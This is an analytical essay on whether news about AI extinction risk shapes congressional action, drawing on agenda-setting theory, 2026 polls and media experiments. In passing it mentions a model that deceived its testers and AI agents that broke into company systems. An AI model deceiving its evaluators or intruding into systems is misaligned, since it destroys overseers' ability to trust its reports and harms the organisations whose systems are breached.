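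Attention can also strengthen an industry. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish a "wave of criticism", which breaks up a monopoly, from a "wave of enthusiasm", which leads the government to set up new institutions to promote a technology. Much of the news about AI is enthusiastic, so more coverage could lead to subsidies. Agreement that something is bad also doesn't determine what the law should be. Almost everyone agrees that drug abuse is bad, yet governments have responded with everything from treatment to prison. Members of Congress would probably agree that human extinction would be bad, but they could cite the danger to support a ban, safety tests or a faster American programme.

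The theory is hard to refute with a few years of evidence because it allows for long quiet periods. But it conflicts with the idea that Congress responds a little more each time coverage increases. Baumgartner and colleagues also expect public priorities to have more effect where procedures make action easy, so a surge of concern about AI should affect the subjects of hearings much more than statutes.

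### Why politicians respond to news

Legislators ignore most news. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, point out that citizens can start caring about a subject without giving anything up, whereas politicians have to take time and staff away from something else. When politicians do respond, they may be using the news to gauge public opinion, worrying about its effect on voters, watching their rivals or learning about the subject.

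Pollsters already ask about AI, so legislators have less need to infer public opinion from the news. But worry about voters can still lead them to respond to coverage that has not moved the polls. Voters tend to judge politicians on whatever issues are in the news, an effect known as priming, so a politician who says nothing about a prominent story may look incompetent or indifferent. Walgrave and Van Aelst think this explains why most responses are quick and symbolic. A statement or a bill with no chance of passing shows concern, while a serious policy takes so long that the story may be over before anyone notices it. On this view, a front-page warning about extinction should produce many statements within days, whether or not the politicians making them intend to do more.

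A legislator who reads the news to follow rivals and colleagues will care more about who is quoted than about how many people see the story. Van Aelst gives the example of Tony Blair, who argued publicly for the Iraq War partly to persuade members of his own party. If a Republican senator endorsed a ban on superintelligence in a little-read newspaper, other Republicans would learn that they could do so too. News could widen the Overton window in this way without reaching many voters.

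News becomes less informative with repetition. A legislator who reads in June that a model deceived its testers learns little from reading it again in July, and a private briefing might have informed them just as well. If legislators responded to coverage mainly because it informed them, advocates would do better to publicise new findings than to publish another open letter.

### When coverage has more influence

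Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of the news media's influence on politicians. Nearly half found a strong influence, but four found hardly any. Walgrave and Van Aelst argued that the results differed partly because the studies covered different issues, outlets, politicians and periods.

Three features of AI extinction risk favour advocates who hope news coverage will move legislators to act. First, people cannot observe the risk for themselves, and news should have more influence on such issues. Shoppers notice rising prices without reading about them, but few citizens can check a claim that a future AI might escape human control. Second, the issue is new to most politicians, who may not have taken a position yet. Third, it is bad news, which tends to get a stronger political response.

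Other features of AI extinction risk make coverage less likely to move legislators. Coverage has more influence when it defines a problem clearly and points to a solution than when it contains "many ifs and mights". Forecasts of extinction are mostly conditional and uncertain, and the experts who make them disagree about what to do. Officials also respond more when they are clearly responsible for a problem, but congressional committees, federal agencies and state governments share responsibility for AI, so each can wait for the others to act. People depend on the news to learn about a risk they cannot see, and nothing in their daily lives will remind them of it when coverage stops.

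The choice of outlet matters because some news reaches politicians indirectly. Walgrave and Van Aelst cite Larry Bartels's finding that *The New York Times* influenced Congress only through its effect on ABC television. They also cite Christiane Eilders's argument that coverage has a strong political effect only if outlets focus on the same issue, frame it similarly and keep covering it. This rarely happens outside a crisis. An open letter may get many outlets to cover AI on the same day, but left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets have framed AI's risks differently.

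Opposition politicians have the most freedom to respond quickly because they can blame the government for a problem without having to fix it. Governments respond more slowly, but their actions are more likely to have consequences. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect responses that are both fast and substantial only from strong presidents. They also expect generalists to follow the headlines more than specialists do. If they are right, the members of Congress who know most about AI will be the least affected by a front-page warning, and the first to respond will often be members with little experience of the subject and little power to pass a bill.

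Timing could also work against advocates. During election campaigns, the news has little influence on what politicians talk about, because candidates work so hard to shape it. In one Australian study, the parties generated almost 85% of campaign stories. The warnings of September 2026 arrived a few weeks before the midterm elections, when candidates had already chosen their subjects. Walgrave and Van Aelst's theory would therefore predict a weak effect on the campaign and possibly a stronger one after November. But the supporting studies mostly measured what parties and candidates said in public, and a committee chair who is not facing a close race might behave differently.

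Walgrave and Van Aelst called their theory preliminary and did not say how to weight each condition. The conditions conflict in the case of AI, so the theory gives no overall prediction. It most clearly implies that Congress will respond to warnings with quick, symbolic action more often than by passing laws.

### When news follows officials

A more sceptical theory holds that legislatures mostly influence media coverage, not the reverse. Kingdon wrote that "the media report what is going on in government, by and large". Walgrave and Van Aelst describe a study by Jack Walker of three safety laws that passed the US Senate, in which *The New York Times* followed the legislative process instead of leading it. Kingdon thought coverage came late because reporters prefer the most dramatic part of the process, which usually comes near the end, long after officials have decided which problems to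 work on.

The theory of "indexing" holds that reporters depend on official sources and tend to cover a policy issue according to how much officials disagree about it. If this applies to AI, an open letter from scientists might get a day or two of coverage, and the subject would then disappear from the news until senators began to argue about it. Advocates would need to persuade a senator before they could expect sustained coverage. AI might be a partial exception, because reporters also treat the heads of AI companies as authorities, and a public dispute between two of them could keep the subject in the news without any help from Congress.

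Wolfe and colleagues accept that news often follows officials, but they think coverage still affects which problems politicians concentrate on, even if it rarely changes what politicians believe. A senator might raise AI extinction at a poorly attended hearing, for instance, and get a second hearing only because newspapers reported the first. Their view is plausible, and it would explain why Kingdon's interviewees did not notice any influence. But if news can only amplify what officials have already started, a warning that no official takes up will achieve very little.

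### Why publicity may slow a bill

Publicity can also hinder a bill that officials do take up. Schattschneider's argument applies to opponents as well as supporters, since a company that is losing quietly in committee can look for allies too. Those allies may bring new ideas of what the bill is about. Wolfe and colleagues describe how legislators can see the same construction project as a boost to the economy or a waste of money, depending on which aspect has their attention.

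Drawing attention to a new aspect of a bill can break up the majority behind it, even if nobody changes their mind about the bill's main purpose. Suppose that 12 of the 21 members of a committee want mandatory safety tests for frontier AI, and 9 do not. Publicity then draws attention to whether the bill should override state AI laws. Of the 12 supporters, 3 will vote for the bill only if it overrides state laws, 3 will vote for it only if it doesn't, and 6 will vote for it either way. Each version now gets 9 votes and loses, although 12 members still want the tests. The sponsors have to find a compromise, which takes time, and they may fail.

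Delay can widen the conflict further. Schattschneider noted that slow and complicated procedures give people more occasions to agitate. When a bill stalls because too many groups are involved, others have time to join, though some of them may support the bill.

Wolfe and colleagues cite research which found that policy experts in Washington already know most of the arguments on an issue, which makes it hard for anyone to redefine it. Committee staff who have heard about Chinese competition for years will not drop a bill because a lobbyist mentions it again. But AI is a newer subject than taxes or highways, and fewer members have settled views about it, so publicity may redefine an AI bill more easily, in the advocates' favour or against them.

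### Predictions that evidence can test

Almost all of these theories allow for an increase in hearings after an AI warning, so the order of events would be more informative than the increase itself. If news influences Congress, hearings should increase after coverage that no official prompted, whereas if news follows officials, coverage should rise after a chair announces a hearing or a senator introduces a bill. The topics of the hearings matter too, because hearings on jobs and electricity prices after warnings about extinction would mean that the conflict had widened in a way the advocates did not want.

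The theories differ more clearly on the speed of bills. Martin Linsky, who studied how the press affected American policymakers in the early 1980s, found that intense coverage made officials feel they had to decide "whether or not they were ready to do so". As van Aelst explains, it also moved decisions to more senior officials. This suggests that coverage should speed bills up, whereas the argument about rival definitions suggests that it should slow them down. Each could be right about different bills, since coverage might speed up a narrow bill with a finished text and no organised opponents but slow down a broad one that threatens several industries. Statistical studies that follow bills from introduction to passage can test this.

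Downs and the theory of positive feedback differ on how long attention will last. Downs expected it to decline once people understood the cost of a solution. Under positive feedback, government activity can itself make news, as it did with crime, where it helped keep attention high after the crime rate stopped rising. If Downs is right about AI, coverage and hearings should decline together as the cost of regulation becomes clear, even if companies continue to release more powerful models. If there is positive feedback, each new bill or investigation should generate more coverage and further hearings. Downs also expected institutions to outlast public interest, so a fair test would include whether any new AI office still had its staff and budget several years later.

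## Polls on concern about AI and its rank among voters' priorities

Polls are relevant to the second claim in the chain, that coverage raises public concern or lawmakers' belief that the public is concerned. Pollsters ask how worried people are about AI, what they want the government to do, and how much AI matters to them compared with other issues. In autumn 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted it regulated, but it ranked far below the cost of living among voters' priorities.

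### How worried people are

Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 American adults on 24–27 September and found that 73% were concerned about AI's threat to human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that "could potentially" threaten human survival, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably express concern.

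Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked a blunter question about how concerned people are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant pointed out that this wording is also ambiguous. Some respondents may consider how likely they think extinction is, while others may only be saying how terrible it would be. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned, but comparing that figure with Quinnipiac's 73% would exaggerate any increase, because the questions differ.

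Other polls from the same weeks found majorities concerned about AI. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports that 62% of registered voters in an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI might get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

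People who worry about AI and human survival may not have in mind the danger that the open letters describe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% considered AI a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition or illegal immigration.

### What people want done

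*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

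More Americans support slowing AI development than stopping it. When Quinnipiac gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) adds that most voters wanted new regulations. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republicans.

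Some of this criticism may have little to do with AI. Only a quarter of Americans had a favourable view of Congress in July, so many would probably have criticised its work on any subject. Similarly, 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, a Pew Research Center report (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), found that 68% disapproved of his performance overall. General discontent with politicians is less likely to explain the support for regulation, because that support includes most Republicans, even though Trump opposes slowing AI down.

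### Where AI ranks

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. But AI came far behind the cost of living in AP-NORC's October poll, so this fear may not have made AI a leading issue in the midterms.

In that poll, 35% of respondents named AI, but even this figure is generous because they could choose several issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll that compared how much voters cared about 13 issues. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Gallup (2026) asks the "most important problem" question every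 month.

| Poll | Sample and date | Result for AI | Results for other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, several choices allowed | 1,119 adults, 8–12 October 2026 | 35% | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
| Poll reported by Gold, list of 13 issues | 1,502 registered voters, September 2026 | Last | All 12 ranked higher |
| Pew, one issue in voters' own words | 2,779 registered voters, 6–12 July 2026 | Below 4% | Economic issues 29%, immigration 7%, health care 5% |
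| Gallup, most important problem | About 1,200 adults, 1–19 July 2026 | Below 0.5% (computers and technology) | Government and poor leadership 28%, economic problems 28% |

Gallup's figure may be too low, because a person who fears losing a job to AI might answer "jobs", which Gallup would count as an economic problem. But even if the figure were several times higher, AI would still rank far behind the economy.

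People can be concerned about AI and still rank it low, because they can worry about several things at once but, when asked to choose, most pick a problem they are already living with. Even Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, said in coverage of the Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI was not most Americans' main concern and should not be.

Congressional staff seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staffers, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those surveyed, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres. If staff still believed this in the autumn, hearing from an advocate that 73% of Americans were worried would have given them little reason to fear losing votes.

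Data centres may influence votes more than extinction risk does. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of registered voters dislike officials who support building data centres in their area, while 8% like them. EconoTimes reported that Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a local building permit, which would do little to reduce extinction risk.

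### Changes since 2023

To tell whether warnings raised concern about AI, pollsters must ask the same question before and after the warnings. Our World in Data notes that such data are rare.

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, within days of the pause letter, how concerned they were that AI might cause human extinction. It found that 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). Without an earlier reading, nobody can tell how much of this concern was due to the letter. YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people that month.

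The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement came out in May. On 20 November YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question, and the total was 43%. The statement may have raised concern for a few weeks, but the November poll showed no lasting increase. By late 2024 the total had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs. Concern about extinction fell by 10 points in the 20 months after the pause letter, while AI models became much more capable.

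It then recovered, and YouGov recorded a rise during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. This new division could make it harder to find 60 votes in the Senate. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar division in a poll of 18–21 September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

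The increase among liberals happened at some point over three years, so it does not measure the effect of the September 2026 warnings. Three other comparisons come closer:

- **Effect on society.** Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. That was up from 36% in August and the highest since the question began in March. Between two polls of 1,000 people each, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points.
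- **Effect on daily life.** In late September, 53% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March the figure was 55%. The big increase had come earlier, from 44% in April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll found.
- **Pace.** By June, between 61% and 65% of every age group already told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Washington Stand. AP-NORC's 64% in October is about the same, though the two pollsters worded their questions differently.

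Together these suggest that the September warnings changed American opinion by a few points at most, and that most of the concern predated them. None of the three questions is about extinction, so they could miss a rise in that fear. They also cannot show whether any increase lasted. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry, but it polled people in the same week as a series of warnings, while the story was still in the news.

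There is less evidence on how voters rank AI among their priorities. Gallup's monthly figures from January to July 2026 put technology below 0.5% in every month except April, when it reached 1%, but they end before September. AP-NORC's 35% comes from after the warnings and has no earlier figure for comparison. The warnings did not displace inflation as a concern. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) describes a poll from 2–5 October, a few weeks later.

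### Causes, conviction and votes

Even a large rise after a warning could have several causes. By September 2026 Americans had also read about AI agents breaking into company systems, and many were angry about electricity bills. Fear for jobs had already grown quickly, with the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rising from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 in Quinnipiac University polls. The split between liberals and conservatives suggests another possible cause. Trump has promoted AI, and people who dislike him may have come to distrust it for that reason. Coverage of extinction may still have contributed, especially if liberals saw more of it or found it more convincing.

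The polls are also weak evidence of how firmly people hold their views. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about independent safety standards, and 86% supported them "even if it slows down AI development". But opponents of a bill would raise others, such as losing ground to China or paying more for services that use AI. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China, so the argument about China would appeal to some people. Pollsters could test whether support lasts by presenting the opposing arguments and asking again, or by asking the same people months later.

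A voter may list AI among several important issues and still vote for the same party as always. Even a voter who cares about AI more than any other issue may not know which party to support. In July, 51% of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 policy areas in the survey. The first party to take a clear position could benefit, but until one does, legislators have little reason to expect to lose their seats over AI.

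Some pollsters also work for people who want a particular answer. An organisation founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry spent heavily to defeat when he ran for Congress in New York, commissioned the poll reported by Gold. Voters of both parties agreed that the public should decide the future of AI, not "billionaires in Silicon Valley". Few people would side with the billionaires when asked that way, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think about any actual policy. The same poll's finding that AI came last of 13 issues is more credible, because it does not help the sponsor. The Future of Life Institute also had a stake in its 2025 poll, in which 64% of Americans agreed with its call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Quinnipiac, which was not campaigning for a ban, found much less support for stopping, but it asked about powerful AI systems in general and offered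 a slowdown as an alternative.

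## Experiments on citizens, newsrooms and legislators

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from that of everything else in the news that month, which a poll taken after the warning cannot do. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give one group a news story and another something else, and compare what they do next. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be luck comes from the story.

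Most experiments measure outcomes researchers can record soon afterwards, such as questionnaire answers, clicks on a link or social media posts. Legislative votes are much harder to study this way, and none of the experiments below randomised news about AI and then recorded how legislators voted.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of warnings about AI extinction often claim that they make people care less about the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim with three online experiments. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme on digitalisation, and numbered 10,800, according to Hoes. The researchers gave different groups different portrayals of AI's risks and compared how worried they were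 about each kind of risk.

People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which still concerned them more than extinction did. The increase supports the claim that coverage raises concern, at least briefly. It is consistent with YouGov's finding that concern about extinction fell during 2023 and 2024, because an effect seen right after reading may fade within weeks.

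*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to trust the study. Hoes announced the paper by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against the people her result helps. She was also careful to say, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which leaves room for cases where it does.

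One such case could arise because a person can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of deepfakes, but has a fixed amount of attention to divide among issues. In Wlezien's model of voting, extinction can gain weight only if another issue loses it. That issue might be discrimination by algorithms or the price of petrol. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, so their experiments cannot show which issue would lose weight.

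Committees and funders face an even harder limit, since a committee cannot use the same meeting time for both superintelligence and facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

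*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into three steps. Hype and investment in AI must have risen, talk of extinction must have caused the rise, and the rise must have reduced work on present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the second step, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the fear of extinction followed. All three steps concern the behaviour of investors, companies and governments, so experiments that measure whether newspaper readers still worry about bias cannot settle the argument.

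For a closer test, researchers could ask congressional staff to divide ten hearings among AI topics, after half of them had read about extinction and half about something unrelated. If the first group gave more hearings to extinction and fewer to discrimination and privacy than the second group did, that would support the critics.

### Which message works best

Public worry puts pressure on legislators only when people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction are a poor way to get people to act, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so their conclusion goes against their own experience.

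Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message a little more than three times on average. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact their representative.

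Messages about jobs ranked first. The three messages about children also did well and scored about equally. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it slightly higher, at fourth.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they cannot rate them all as important. It shows how the messages rank and how far apart they are, but only relative to one another. One message has to come first and another last, whether all 18 make people more willing to act or none does. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that read no messages, so they cannot say whether a warning about extinction makes people more or less likely to call their representative. Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a message can raise concern and still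 seem less compelling than one about jobs.

Respondents also didn't have to act on the messages. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which scored highest in the survey, might therefore produce fewer phone calls than its score suggests. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single odd one could distort the results. One about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real considerably lowered the average for mental health. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher, although the theme's poor results across so many groups suggest that the wording was not the only problem.

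Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the same mechanisms apply to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them because they say it influenced opinion. Their after-the-fact explanation, which may be right, is that many viewers in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the threat was not abstract to them.

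They also point to internet searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low after the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement, and for "AI regulation", which were close to zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This is weak evidence about public pressure, as they concede, because searches follow the news and few people look up a phrase like "AI regulation" before writing to a senator.

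Even if messages about jobs and children mobilise more people, advocates who want to prevent extinction still need the resulting law to help. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which could also apply to more dangerous systems. They accept that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. If a message about jobs mobilised three times as many people as one about extinction, but the laws it produced were only a quarter as likely to address loss of control, these advocates would do better with the message about extinction. The survey measured something close to the difference in mobilisation, but nobody has measured how much the resulting laws would differ in their likelihood of addressing loss of control.

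A study of climate policy suggests that the theme may matter less than whether people think they can achieve anything. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) describes an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Some learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. This raised their belief that the government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average), and it did not lead them to do more for the cause. Others also watched a short fictional film about activists whose efforts led to the law. Their belief rose by 0.5 standard deviations, they were 54% more likely to look up information about climate marches, and they gave 19% more to lobbying organisations.

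Donations cost money, so they are better evidence of commitment than a choice between messages. The result also raises the possibility that a film about citizens who win a law on superintelligence might move people who feel helpless after a bare warning. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test this. They found that storytelling made less difference than the theme, but their stories were only a sentence long.

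### Bank scandals and support for regulation

Advocates can also publicise what AI companies have done wrong instead of what AI might do in future. Nobody has run a large experiment on scandals at AI companies, but banks offer a useful comparison. Financial regulation is technical, few voters follow it, and banks have a lot of influence when the public isn't paying attention.

For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed about 17,500 people in six countries between February and May 2020. Each participant read one of eight mock news articles based on real reporting. Five of the articles described a scandal at a large bank in the reader's own country, such as the predatory practices of Wells Fargo in the United States. One of these stuck to the facts, one added comments from a left-wing party, and one added comments from a right-wing party. A fourth focused on the bank's hold over its regulators,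 and a fifth on the experience of a single victim. The comparison group read about an ordinary company with no scandal, such as the retailer Office Depot.

Participants then rated their agreement with six statements, including one that executives whose excessive risks endanger the economy should go to jail. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating more support for strict regulation. Each of the five scandal articles raised the average score by between 0.10 and 0.13 points, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. The average would rise by a similar amount if about one reader in nine moved up a full point and the rest did not change.

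Learning about a victim moved readers toward the banks' critics about as much as learning about captured regulators did, and the difference between the two framings was not significant. An upbeat article about the bank and its chief executive had no significant effect in either direction.

Between August and October 2020, Culpepper and colleagues repeated the test with different banks and scandals, using only the article about captured regulators. The effect persisted across the six countries combined but shrank to 0.06 points, and results were uneven between countries.

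| Country | Effect on support for regulation, February–May 2020 | Effect with new scandals, August–October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Increase | Increase |
| France | Increase | Increase |
| Germany | Increase | Not significant |
| Switzerland | Not significant | Not significant |
| United Kingdom | Not significant | Increase |
| United States | Increase | Not significant |

Much of this variation could be chance, since few of the differences between countries are statistically significant. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the lack of an American effect in the second round to the heated election campaign of September 2020. If they are right, the AI warnings of September 2026, which also came weeks before an election, may have faced the same difficulty. But they had not predicted this, and they gave a different explanation for the Swiss results, that people in Switzerland trust their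 banks more. Coverage of AI developers could build on some existing distrust. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42% thought that developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

Anger seems to explain part of the effect of scandals, according to the team's report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The paper itself contains more evidence that the article taught readers something new than that it reminded them of what they already knew. An extinction forecast may provoke less anger than a bank scandal, because nobody has suffered the harm yet and no company has clearly broken a rule. A report that an AI company had hidden a failed safety test would be more like the bank scandal, so these experiments are better evidence for publicising misconduct than for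 publicising forecasts.

The experiments also measured opinion rather than salience. Participants said how strictly they wanted the government to regulate banks, but not how much this would affect their vote. For AI, most of the shift in opinion may already have happened, since a large majority of Americans support independent safety standards. The experiments don't show whether a scandal would make people care enough to change their vote. They also don't show how long the effect lasted, since participants answered right after reading the article.

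*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) found that news stories had large effects on readers' factual beliefs, but effects close to zero on their political attitudes and policy preferences. Its four experiments with Focus Online, a news site that reaches about 45% of German adults who use the internet, had 15,232 participants in total and covered crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. They compared true and false stories, presented either as the site's own journalism or as sponsored content.

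The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they made different comparisons. Culpepper and colleagues compared people who had read about a bank scandal with people who had read about something else. Anand and colleagues compared people who had read accurate and inaccurate news on the same subject. If merely thinking about crime makes readers want tougher laws, both groups would have shifted their views, and the comparison would not detect it. Most people also have settled views on crime and the economy. AI is a newer subject, so it is more like bank regulation, on which fewer people have settled views. Still, the German experiments give reason to doubt that learning a worrying fact about AI will change which policy someone wants.

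### News stories and public discussion

Participants in all of these studies read what a researcher gave them, but outside an experiment most people ignore most news. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) avoided this problem by randomising when real news outlets published their stories.

Getting newsrooms to agree took nearly five years, because journalists do not let outsiders decide what they print and they compete to publish first. The researchers recruited 48 American outlets, most of them small, and used 33 of them in the main experiments. For each experiment, they chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. A group of two to five outlets then agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each prepared an article. Editors kept control of the content, but the articles could not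 depend on breaking news, because nobody knew when they would run.

The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and chose one of them at random. The outlets published in that week and carried on as normal in the other. The researchers compared the number of Twitter posts in the two weeks about the whole policy area, not just about the articles. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

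An average of about three extra articles increased discussion of the policy area by 19.4% on the first day, or 4,442 posts. The number of different authors of these posts rose by 23.9% that day. The effect faded and was gone by about the sixth day. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 additional posts, which is 62.7% of an average day's discussion or 10.4% of a week's. The increase was about the same among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and users with many or few followers.

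The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the position of the articles. This doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind, because the articles may have encouraged people who already agreed with them to speak up. The shift could still be useful to an advocate, because a legislative aide who looks at constituents' posts may care about an increase in support for an AI bill even if the people posting already supported it.

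These are large effects for three articles in small publications, and bigger outlets may have bigger effects. King and colleagues looked separately at an unexpected *New York Times* story on fracking and drinking water, and found that discussion rose by more than 300% in one day. However, they had not randomised that story, and they chose it because little else was happening in that policy area at the time.

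Open letters about AI resemble this experiment in that they get many outlets to write about the same subject at once. But King and colleagues deliberately picked quiet weeks, and a letter released during a war or a budget fight might achieve less. The articles covered subjects that readers already knew, and extinction was not among them. A letter signed by Nobel laureates might achieve more, because the letter is itself a news event and the experiment's articles could not be.

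The study measured public conversation, although its title refers to national agendas. King and colleagues assume that officials respond to this conversation, and cite other research to that effect, but they did not record whether any official did. A surge in discussion that disappears in six days may prompt a senator's statement, but a committee usually needs longer to arrange a hearing. Advocates would need new stories every week to keep discussion going, and the experiment does not show whether the fifth story in a row would work as well as the first.

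### Emails and stories for legislators

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what would make legislators pay attention to AI policy. Together with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background about the think tank. They counted who clicked on links to further material and who registered for and attended a webinar.

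Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, which surprised them because AI is so technical. Emails framing AI as an ethical issue did no better or worse than emails framing it as an economic one.

The percentages are relative differences between the groups, not shares of all offices. If 3 in 100 control offices had clicked, for example, a 34% increase would mean that about 4 in 100 did so after receiving a story. The person who clicked may also have been an assistant. Clicking takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, and a legislator who attends a webinar may leave opposed to regulation.

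The experiment took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT and the open letters, according to the researchers' account in the Living Library. Offices responded more strongly in states with less experience of AI policy. If novelty was part of the appeal, the same emails would probably get a weaker response now that legislators hear about AI so often. Engagement was also higher in more professional legislatures, roughly those where members have more staff, pay and time. Congress has more of all three than most state legislatures, which might make it more responsive, but its members also receive far more mail.

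Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. This is compatible with Schiff and Schiff's findings, which measured engagement rather than support, because a story could lead a legislator to keep reading and then vote no. For instance, a story about one family may lead a legislator to think about that family's choices instead of the policy. Whether this happens with AI is unknown, and advocates who test messages only by counting clicks would not detect it.

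Asking legislators what they would do about a news item is only slightly closer to measuring policy. A member who tells a researcher that she would raise a story about AI in committee loses nothing by saying so, and may want to seem responsible. Her answer is better evidence that she considers the story important than that she will act on it.

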